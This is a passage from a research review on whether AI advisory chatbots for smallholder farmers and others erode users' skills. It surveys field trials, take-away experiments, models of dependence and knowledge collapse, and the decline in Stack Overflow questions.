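The company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers who used the five services in Kenya and Bihar. It asked how likely they were to recommend the service, from 0 to 10, and subtracted the percentage who answered 6 or less from the percentage who answered 9 or 10. The result averaged 60, compared with 26 for other digital farming services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Farmers evidently like the chatbots, but satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, since Wu would presumably have given his app a high score in June.

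A third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to have trouble. The problem is probably more common among smallholders in general, because 30% of the people surveyed had a degree or similar qualification. A farmer who does not understand the advice can ignore it or follow it blindly, and is unlikely to learn much either way.

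Half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice said they could not get or afford the supplies. Pethe gives the example of a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize leaves. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a destructive caterpillar, and recommends a spray she cannot afford. The diagnosis does not save this year's maize, though it may help her recognise the pest next year.

There is less evidence on whether the answers are right. Singh and colleagues reported in 2024 that FarmerChat successfully answered more than 75% of questions, but they used language models to help evaluate the answers, and a relevant answer can still be wrong. FarmerChat also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now far out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

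Collis and colleagues have since released sets of questions with reference answers, so that developers can test and compare language models on smallholder farming. But a clearly written question is easier than a real one, which may reach the model through a bad phone line and two translations. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) is testing FarmerChat with farmers in India and Kenya. Its reviewers check whether answers are technically accurate and whether farmers could afford to follow them. Rural 21 reported only preliminary observations from this work, with no accuracy figures.

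An average score would also hide the most harmful errors. Suppose one herbicide answer in 1,000 would kill the crop. If a million farmers each asked one herbicide question a season and followed the answer, about 1,000 of them would lose their crops. Yet a test of 500 herbicide questions would have about a 60% chance of finding no such error. Developers would need to deliberately look for dangerous answers, for example by asking the chatbot about many combinations of crop and chemical.

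In preliminary observations, farmers trusted FarmerChat more when its advice agreed with their own experience and with what other advisory services had told them. That is a sensible way to judge advice, as long as they gained the experience independently of the chatbot. A farmer who has followed the chatbot for several seasons will mostly remember how its advice turned out, and may have little idea what else would have worked.

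The economic benefits are uncertain too. The World Bank cites profits up to 4.7 times higher with Virtual Agronomist, but the best result does not show what a typical farmer gained. Those who signed up may also have been better farmers already.

### Kenyan business owners with an AI mentor

In the best completed trial of AI advice on livelihood decisions, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan small business owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and shops where people could print documents or go online. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

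Half the participants got unlimited use of an AI mentor on WhatsApp, which ran on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions, explaining the benefits of each and how to carry it out. A restaurant owner might ask about changing the menu, or a milk seller about what else to sell. The other half got a standard business guide. Few people read such guides, so it probably helped this group little, but because both groups had received something, they had the same reason to report good results.

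The researchers surveyed everyone three times beforehand and four times in the two months afterwards. They combined revenue and profit into one index and, as they had planned in advance, compared businesses that had started above and below the median:

| Businesses | Effect of the AI mentor, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
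| Above the median at the start | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

The mentor made no clear difference on average, but the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse with it than similar businesses without it, while the stronger ones did about 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain, because the interval for the stronger businesses just includes zero.

This is the reverse of what happened to the taxi drivers and customer-support workers, among whom the least skilled gained most. Those workers had a narrow task and could often use a suggestion as it stood, but a business owner has to decide which suggestions suit her shop. If the mentor proposes lower prices, a shop with a thin profit margin could lose money, while a busier one might attract enough extra customers to benefit.

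In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker businesses did worse because their owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead concludes that owners differed in which advice they chose to carry out, and that neither their questions nor the advice they received seemed to account for the gap in results.

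The later explanation fits how the mentor worked, because every list of suggestions left the owner to choose. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to follow particular suggestions. Owners of struggling businesses may have chosen badly, or may have recognised the best suggestion but lacked the money for it. These possibilities call for different remedies, because better judgement would not help an owner who cannot afford to act on it.

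If judgement explains the trial's result, a farmer who can tell good advice from bad might gain from an assistant that harms her neighbour, and she would gain less if years of relying on it weakened that ability. The trial offers no direct evidence of such a decline. It lasted only two months, most participants were not farmers, and the researchers measured how the businesses did with the mentor but did not test the owners' decisions after taking it away. A newer model than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, might make fewer bad suggestions, though the owner would still have to choose among them.

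### Trials with farmers

Two large randomised trials of FarmerChat are under way. The researchers have publicly registered their plans, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. Neither registration includes results yet.

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, with about 3,000 participants. In 150 villages, the project helps farmers install the chatbot FarmerChat and advises them on how to ask questions. In another 150, farmers watch a short video featuring a local farmer, meant to raise their ambitions and encourage them to think of new ways of doing things. A further 150 villages get both, and the rest get neither. The main outcomes include farmers' knowledge, their use of recommended practices and their ability to make decisions. The trial covers two seasons and ends in March 2027.

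If farmers with both the video and the app learn more than those with the app alone, a chatbot's effect on skill may depend partly on people's frame of mind when they use it.

The other trial covers more than 2,600 households in 317 villages in the Oromia region of Ethiopia. Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, plan to train extension agents to use FarmerChat in 106 villages. In another 106, agents will get the same training and also encourage farmers to use it themselves. The remaining 105 are for comparison. The trial runs until January 2028 and measures both farmers' knowledge and their confidence in their decisions. Measuring both will be useful because farmers who became more confident without knowing more would be less likely to check the advice.

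The Oromia trial may be too small to detect modest benefits. It can reliably detect only increases in farm revenue of about 21% or more, whereas the weekly calls in Odisha increased harvests by about 4%. For farming practices, it can detect effects as small as 0.17 to 0.19 standard deviations. If its knowledge test is about as sensitive, it should detect a gain like the Nepal app's (0.35) but could easily miss one like Odisha's (0.11), or a loss of the same size. Because FarmerChat is free, some farmers in the comparison villages of either trial may start using it, which would make any effect look smaller.

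J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a smaller pilot in Kenya that combines a supply network with a WhatsApp assistant for farmers and for the local traders who sell them supplies and advice. The assistant answers questions and also sends summaries and notifications to help traders work out what farmers need. This could help people like the farmer who knew she had armyworm but could not get a suitable treatment. It also links the chatbot to the dealers whose advice it might otherwise have replaced, and the partners include the Kenyan arm of OCP, a fertiliser company. The pilot runs until January 2027 and compares the whole package with the usual service. A later, full-scale trial is to include a group that gets only the advice, which should show how much the help with supplies adds.

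None of the three descriptions mentions testing farmers' decisions after taking the assistant away. The knowledge tests in Nakuru and Oromia will partly do this, if farmers answer without consulting the app. Lower scores in the FarmerChat villages than in the comparison villages would be direct evidence that the assistant had harmed farmers' knowledge, whether through forgetting or missed learning. The researchers could also test practical skill at little cost by having farmers in both sets of villages put their phones away, giving them some diseased and healthy leaves, and asking what they would do about each.

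## Experiments that give people a language model and then remove it

In these experiments, researchers give some people a chatbot, take it away, and compare their unassisted performance with that of people who never had it. Psychologists and economists have run many such experiments, but none with farmers. Most used tasks that take an hour or less, such as school exercises, puzzles and small programming jobs, though one trial followed patent lawyers in their own profession for three months.

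A lower score after using AI can mean that people learned less than they would have without it, that they did not try as hard after the AI was removed, or that they lost an ability they once had. Only the last is atrophy, and it is the hardest of the three to produce in an hour-long experiment.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

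The school had placed pupils in classes at random, and each class practised in one of three ways. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes and an instruction to give pupils hints instead of answers.

| Practice with | Average practice score | Average exam score |
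|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% (48% higher) | 26.7% (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% (127% higher) | 31.7% (no significant difference) |

The 17% is a relative figure, equivalent to 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 10. The estimate for GPT Tutor rules out a loss of more than about 3 points. But the pupils who used it did no better in the exam, despite having done more than twice as well in practice.

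GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" They compared exam questions whose practice versions the chatbot usually got right with those it usually got wrong, and found only weak signs that its errors had misled pupils. They concluded that pupils had mainly used it as a "crutch", in which case a more accurate chatbot would not have solved the problem.

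Nobody tested the pupils at the start of each session, so the results cannot show that anyone got worse at maths. The most likely explanation is that pupils who copied answers learned less from the practice.

### Engineers with an unfamiliar library

Experienced workers can also fail to learn. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial, backed by the AI company Anthropic, of 52 freelance and professional software engineers recruited through an online platform for paid tasks. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution.

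Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. However, the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The typical engineer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned more because they dealt with these errors.

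They also watched recordings of how people had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
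| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 engineers in the first three rows averaged about 69%, similar to those without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the more skilled programmers may have asked better questions.

### Making help more expensive

The logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, randomly varied the price of help. Its 124 participants, all with degrees, solved puzzles for 8 minutes alone, 20 minutes with help available to some of them, and 8 minutes alone again. Each puzzle gave five clues to the order of six objects. Participants with access to help could click to reveal where one object belonged. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, not a language model.

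Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved, and those offered help lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points each time they asked for it. People asked 6.7 times on average when they lost 0.1 points and 3.3 times when they lost 0.18. From the first phase to the last, the group without help improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, compared with 1.66 for the 0.18-point group and 1.32 for the 0.1-point group. The difference in requests between the two help groups, and the difference in improvement between the 0.1-point group and the group without help, are significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, at the 10% level). All three groups improved, so if help at 0.1 points did harm, it slowed learning rather than reducing existing skill.

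Participants who spent a larger share of their time working on their own before asking the model for help improved more, while the number of requests they made did not predict improvement. Each extra minute of working alone, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. The researchers did not assign how long people worked alone, so more determined participants may have both worked alone for longer and improved more.

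### Students who learned more with AI

AI does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study a technical topic and write an essay about it. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Cheating may explain some of the initial gain, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted to breaking them reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

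*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that the gains went mainly to students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who had asked it to write text lost their gains when the AI was removed. Like the software engineers, the students chose how to use it.

Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial at the University of Minnesota in which about 100 law students used Google's Gemini either from the start or only for a final edit. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used AI early did better later, even without it. An AI that helps someone understand unfamiliar material may leave them better prepared for the next task, whereas Turkish pupils who copied an answer missed the practice they were meant to get.

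### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues studied effort as well as ability in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. A randomly chosen group practised fraction problems with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, and people could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

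| Final problems, without AI | Participants analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 305 of 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 585 of 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not a significant difference) |
| Experiment 3, reading | 168 of 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who could not do fractions, but people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. The analysis kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the control group, so the AI group probably included more people who were weak at fractions.

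In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before anyone had AI, and the researchers used it to exclude about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a side panel of worked examples and took it away before the final problems, so that both groups lost some help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which suggests that uneven exclusions in the first experiment had greatly exaggerated its result. Among people who had answered all the preliminary questions correctly, the AI group still solved fewer of the final problems than the control group, 78% compared with 85%.

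The reading experiment also used a preliminary question to decide whom to exclude. As a further check, the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size, and an 11-point gap remained.

Skipping problems explains at most about half of the lower score in each experiment. Skipped problems counted as wrong, but the gap between the groups in skipping was only about half the gap in solving. Some of the remainder may be due to half-hearted effort, and some to missed practice. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem that the control group had worked through unaided a few minutes earlier.

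Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might persist less. After getting answers in seconds, they may find working alone unusually slow. They also have fewer chances to discover that they can solve a hard problem if they keep going. The experiments did not test either explanation. In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints skipped 5%. The two groups had done about equally well on the preliminary questions, but they may still have differed in patience.

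The participants also had little reason to persist with the fractions, since they were paid a few dollars whatever they answered. A farmer whose crop is at stake has a much stronger reason to keep trying. In the logic-puzzle study, where correct answers earned a bonus, people who had been offered cheap help were as accurate in the last phase as everyone else but took longer (112 seconds a puzzle, against 92 for those who had never had help).

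### Has anyone lost a skill they already had?

Among the short studies, the fraction experiments come closest to showing skill atrophy, because most adults learned fractions at school. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the preliminary ones, while the control group scored about the same on both. People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so they had more likely lost some momentum or motivation. They might have recovered by the next day, but the researchers tested them only once, right after removing the AI.

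A trial with patent lawyers is much more informative about experienced workers. Its registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, called for junior and senior lawyers to draft parts of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, and to do both again three months later. In between, law firms would introduce the tool for ordinary use. Raters who did not know who had used AI would judge the work.

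The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports an experiment by David Autor and colleagues with 133 lawyers at 11 firms. AI improved the quality of their work by about a third of a standard deviation while they had it, and juniors gained most. After the researchers took it away, the senior lawyers who had used it were 0.45 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a typical lawyer from the 50th percentile to about the 67th.

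Juniors were no better on average than the control group, but Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that their scores were more often either poor or good. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI helping some juniors learn faster while replacing learning for others. The juniors with poor scores may not have forgotten anything, because learning nothing for three months would also have left them behind colleagues who kept practising.

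The senior lawyers had the most skill to lose, but on average they improved, which is evidence against the atrophy argument, at least over three months. They may have known enough to recognise a good idea in an AI draft and use it later. An experienced farmer might do the same with an AI explanation of a pest, though she would have fewer chances to practise in three months than a lawyer who drafts every week.

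### Why people misjudge their own ability

Pupils who had practised with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, although they had. Pupils with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but their scores were no higher. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used AI knew more but did not rate their knowledge any higher.

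The software engineers judged their own learning more accurately. Those with AI rated their learning lower than the others did, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. People do not always overrate themselves after using AI, but their impressions cannot replace a test.

People judge their learning partly by how smoothly the work went. Fan draws on a distinction in psychology between performance, which is how well someone does while practising, and learning, which is what they can still do later and in new conditions. Trying to remember a method or find a mistake makes practice feel less successful, but often makes the learning last. An assistant that supplies the answer removes this effort, along with the mistakes that would have shown people what they did not know.

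Finished work also combines the person's contribution with the AI's, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. The puzzle study's researchers had this problem even with complete records. When they used people's results from the middle phase to predict how those people would later perform alone, the predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who had not.

Yao cites experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and felt more confident, even after the AI had made errors. Similarly, a farmer who has followed good AI advice for three seasons may take her healthy crops as evidence of her own skill at diagnosing pests rather than the assistant's.

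### From minutes to years

Multiplying these short-term losses would not give a reliable estimate of the effect of long-term use. If each 15-minute session lowered people's scores by six points and the losses added up, they would be unable to solve any fraction problems after 13 sessions. The effect could fade overnight, or it could return at about the same size each time someone loses the AI. But short experiments can miss harm, because forgetting usually takes months and people may grow more dependent as asking the AI becomes a habit. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less with newer AI agents, which do whole programming tasks with little human involvement, than with the chat assistant they tested.

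Benefits can also take time to appear, as they did for the customer-support workers who lost their AI during outages. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in results between shorter and longer periods of AI use, but even a full university course is short compared with a farming career.

A few studies cover longer periods. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. This suggests that gaps in learning can persist, but it does not show how repeated use affects an established skill.

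*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues that lasted several weeks. Participants' accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined from week to week. Growing reliance on AI might explain the decline, but so could boredom or harder items, because the study had no comparison group without AI.

The evidence that spans years is observational. Fan's *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of answers on a commercial maths platform over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Fan reports that they remembered less in supervised tests, while scores in unsupervised tests rose. This is a warning about never-skilling, or failing to acquire a skill in the first place, since the students were still learning the material. The data did not show who had used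 AI, but a general decline in ability would not explain why unsupervised scores rose.

Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. He could not observe their AI use, so he looked for signs of it in how they practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among programmers who had not reached elite contests, those who showed these signs more strongly by one standard deviation tended to gain about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of the average gain. He found no clear relationship among programmers who had reached the elite contests, which ban AI.

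Yao interprets this to mean that programmers who let AI replace their practice rarely qualify for these contests, while those who qualify use it to practise better. But the measure is crude, because good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt. The difference between the two groups is also only just statistically significant. The ratings show slower improvement rather than a loss of existing skill.

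Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced a human opponent, so players still had to choose their own moves, and they had to compete without it.

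## Whether a whole community can lose the ability to notice errors and recover

A farmer whose skills have faded may still be fairly safe if her neighbours have kept theirs. When her crop does badly, she can see that other fields look better and ask what their owners did. But if her neighbours follow the same adviser, they have probably made the same mistake, and they may have forgotten the same skills.

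### An error that everyone shares

Suppose 100 farmers in one village decide for themselves, and each makes a serious mistake in one season out of five, independently of the others. In a second village, 100 farmers all follow one adviser, which gives seriously wrong advice in one season out of twenty.

| | Deciding separately | Sharing an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed crops a season | 20 | 5 |
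| Failed crops in a typical season | 12 to 28 | 0 |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same season | Practically zero | 5% |
| Chance of at least one such season in 20 | Practically zero | 64% |

The second village loses only a quarter as many crops on average, but its crops all fail at the same time, which is called correlated failure. In the first village, a family with a failed crop can borrow food or seed from about 80 households that did well. In the second, when one family's crop fails, so does everyone else's, and nobody can help. American farmers had a similar problem when their tractors lost satellite guidance in the same week.

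The shared error is also harder to notice. In the first village, a farmer can compare her failed crop with healthy ones grown in the same weather. In the second, every field looks equally bad, so farmers could reasonably blame the rain.

A few independent farmers would make the adviser's large errors much easier to notice. If ten people in the second village kept deciding for themselves, the average loss would rise from 5 crops a season to 6.5, but when the adviser was wrong, about eight of those ten would have a healthy crop for everyone else to see. They would not expose small errors. If yields varied as much as cotton yields did in Warangal, ten farmers could reliably reveal an error only if it reduced the harvest by at least about 2.8 quintals an acre, which is over a third of the average.

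Real villages differ less sharply than these two. Farmers without an adviser also make mistakes together, as they did in Warangal's seed fads, and an AI assistant that is wrong about sesame may be right about rice. But farmers who use different apps may still get the same errors, because different apps can run on the same model. The early version of FarmerChat and the Kenyan business mentor both ran on GPT-4.

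*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to compare specialised AI systems, which learn from local data or data on one topic, with a single system for everyone. In the model, replacing the specialised systems with the single one makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate about at least one topic. People could still be better informed overall, but a farmer, for example, might end up with less accurate beliefs about her district's soil.

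### Why people might not go back

Suppose the second village does notice that its adviser has become unreliable. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when people who rely on AI would return to working without it.

Each person in the model either works alone and earns an amount equal to their own skill, s, or uses AI and earns a fixed amount, b. Skill runs from 0 (none) to 1 (expert). It grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI:

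- without AI: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
- with AI: ds/dt = −λs

The rate λ determines how quickly skill changes. From time to time, each person looks at what a randomly chosen other person earns, and is more likely to switch to that person's way of working if that person earns more. But they copy only the choice to use AI or not, so an AI user who imitates a successful expert starts with their own remaining skill.

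In a population of experts, everyone earns 1. The first person to try AI earns b, so AI spreads only if b is greater than 1.

In a population that has relied on AI for a long time, everyone earns b and has almost no skill. The first person to stop relying on AI earns almost nothing, and their skill improves only while they work without it. Lambiotte shows that quitting spreads only if quitters' average skill during their time without AI is greater than b. At the paper's default values, b must be below about 0.32 for this to happen. When b is between about 0.32 and 1, expert populations and AI-dependent populations both stay as they are.

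When b = 0.6, AI users earn 40% less than they would as experts, yet they do not go back to working without AI. If people reconsider about once a week, then under the default values a leaver needs four to five weeks to relearn enough to earn 0.6, the same as AI users. Lambiotte's equations imply that about half of leavers give up within the first week and only about 6% last long enough to earn that much. Each leaver wins over 0.57 other people on average before returning to AI, so 100 leavers would recruit about 57, who would recruit about 33, and the movement would die out.

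Everyone would be better off if they all stopped using AI together. After five weeks without it, their skill would have reached about 0.63, and nobody would gain by going back. AccComp unintentionally did something similar when it switched off its program and its accountants had to relearn the work. The trap in the model therefore depends on people quitting one at a time, while AI is still available.

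Experts would never have adopted an AI worth 0.6, but they might have adopted it when it was worth more. Lambiotte simulated this by raising b from 0.6 to 1.2 and later lowering it back. In these simulations, people also chose at random between the two ways of working in 2% of their reviews. Every simulated population returned to working without AI if b had stayed at 1.2 for 15 weeks, but none did if it had stayed there for 17. For farmers, the equivalent might be an assistant that gives excellent advice until a new pest arrives.

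Random trials also make returning easier, because they keep producing people who work without AI. With 2% random trials, a dependent population returns once b falls below 0.48 instead of 0.32, but it still doesn't return when b is 0.6.

The 0.32 threshold depends on how fast people relearn. The speed of forgetting has no effect on it, because a long-term AI user has already lost nearly all their skill. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold to 0.49, and people return at b = 0.6 only if that speed is a little more than three times the default. Real people may have an advantage here, since early psychologists found that people relearned skills in less time than they had first taken to learn them.

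The outcome also depends on who still has the skill. Suppose 70% of a population use AI, average skill is 0.6 and b is 0.6. If everyone who works without AI is an expert, the population returns to independent work. If only half of them are experts, and more of the AI users are experts so that average skill is still 0.6, everyone ends up using AI. Skill affects the outcome about three times as much when the person who has it still works without AI, because other people can see what it earns and because practice maintains it. A survey that measures only a village's average skill could miss this difference.

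### What Lambiotte leaves out

Experts in the model can set an example but cannot teach. Training would help people who stop relying on AI relearn their skills faster, and Lambiotte expects it to make returning to unaided work easier. AccComp's accountants had compulsory courses and colleagues who had once done the work by hand, but the model has no such colleagues left once everyone has relied on AI for long enough.

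People in the model also never plan ahead. A real farmer might accept one poor season if she expected several better ones afterwards, although a family with no savings could not. AI is also worth the same to everyone in the model, but a skilled farmer may get more from it because she catches its mistakes. When Lambiotte let skill increase the value of AI, the range of b in which a population can get stuck narrowed.

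The model makes returning look too easy, partly because people in it see exactly what others earn. Cotton growers in Warangal could rarely tell from a harvest who had chosen good seed. The default speeds are illustrative. If farmers reconsidered once a season, the same ratio of speeds would mean relearning took about five seasons. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so 0.32 is not an estimate for any real community.

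*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions from different assumptions. It adds a penalty for unoriginal work, which grows as more people use AI. In the model, a population could settle at either low AI use and high skill or high AI use and low skill. Making the AI's output more varied made heavy use harder to reverse, because it reduced the penalty that had been pushing people away from AI. The penalty matters more to writers than to farmers, whose pest control does not need to be original.

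*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) found a sudden drop in human ability as AI improved. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, human ability stayed above 0.8 until AI ability reached 0.8, but was 0.16 when AI ability reached 0.9. Where the drop occurs depends on assumptions, such as AI being able to do about 70% of professional mental work.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

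In Lambiotte's model, people lose only their own skill. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines knowledge that a whole community shares. Its model is about decisions in general but is easy to describe in terms of farming.

To treat a pest, a farmer needs general knowledge, such as how the insect breeds and what kills it, and she needs to know what is happening in her own field. In the model, knowledge of the field is useless without the general knowledge. When she examines her crop, she learns about her field and also adds a little to what everyone knows. She ignores that contribution when deciding how much effort to make, because she benefits only from what she learns about her own field. General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new pests arrive, so the community has to keep renewing it.

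Now an AI gives her accurate advice about her own field. She sensibly puts less effort into examining it, and at first her decisions improve. But when everyone does this, less new knowledge reaches the community. People then know less about how to interpret what they find in their fields, so examining them becomes less worthwhile and effort falls further.

Whether this continues until no shared knowledge is left depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more of it falls by 1%. A self-reinforcing collapse is possible only if the elasticity is above 4, which is a steep response. Halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth at an elasticity of 4, compared with a half at an elasticity of 1.

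Above 4, a community that starts with plenty of shared knowledge can keep it, while one that starts with little loses it. If the AI is accurate enough, every community loses it. Below 4, shared knowledge shrinks but settles at a level above zero.

More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. In the model, welfare first rises with accuracy because people get better advice. It then falls because each further improvement in the advice helps less, while the loss of shared knowledge does more harm. This happens even when the elasticity is below 4, though only a high elasticity produces a sudden collapse.

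Acemoglu and colleagues consider a drastic remedy, in which a regulator would withhold AI advice until shared knowledge had recovered and then limit the accuracy of the advice. They also find that pooling knowledge among more people always raises welfare. They describe their analysis as purely theoretical and do not estimate the elasticity for any occupation.

### Objections to the collapse model

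Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the loss of shared knowledge a real risk but dispute how likely a collapse is. Their most important objection is that the outcome depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. This elasticity probably also varies between occupations. Doctors may keep making an effort when AI answers well because they have licences and reputations to protect, while farmers have no licence to lose but depend on the harvest for their living.

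Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this with a version of their model in which AI contributes a fixed amount of general knowledge. That contribution prevents a complete collapse, but more accurate advice still reduces the total. If AI's contribution instead grows with its accuracy, as Kallel and El Louadi assume, better AI could increase shared knowledge. Which version fits farming may depend on the question. AI might discover how a pest resists a chemical, for example, but someone would still have to report that the pest had reached the district.

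The model also divides knowledge into two fixed kinds, so it cannot represent new skills such as judging an AI's advice. Kallel and El Louadi add that people have raised similar alarms since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory. This is a reason for caution, but they accept that AI differs from writing because it can do the reasoning as well as store the results. Finally, they object that the remedy is unrealistic, since no company wants to make its own product less accurate. They would prefer to improve how people pool their knowledge.

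One test they propose, checking whether AI advice itself gets worse as shared knowledge shrinks, would not settle the matter. The original equations hold the AI's accuracy fixed. People in the model decide badly because they no longer have the general knowledge to use the advice, so the advice could stay excellent throughout a collapse.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model completely replaces the last, so no older people remain to keep knowledge and pass it on. Igloolik had such people, including the elder who corrected the course of a search party following a GPS receiver. But elders can protect a community only while someone is still learning from them.

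### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, comes closest to a real test of these ideas. Anyone can read the answers, so a programmer who solves one person's problem also adds to public knowledge, while someone who asks a chatbot does not.

The number of new questions has fallen to almost nothing. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these figures from the site's own database:

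| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak month) | 207,204 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 |

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with two similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users could not easily get ChatGPT, and with two sites about mathematics, at which ChatGPT was still weak. Within six months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. Experts and beginners both posted less, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so ChatGPT was not just replacing poor questions.

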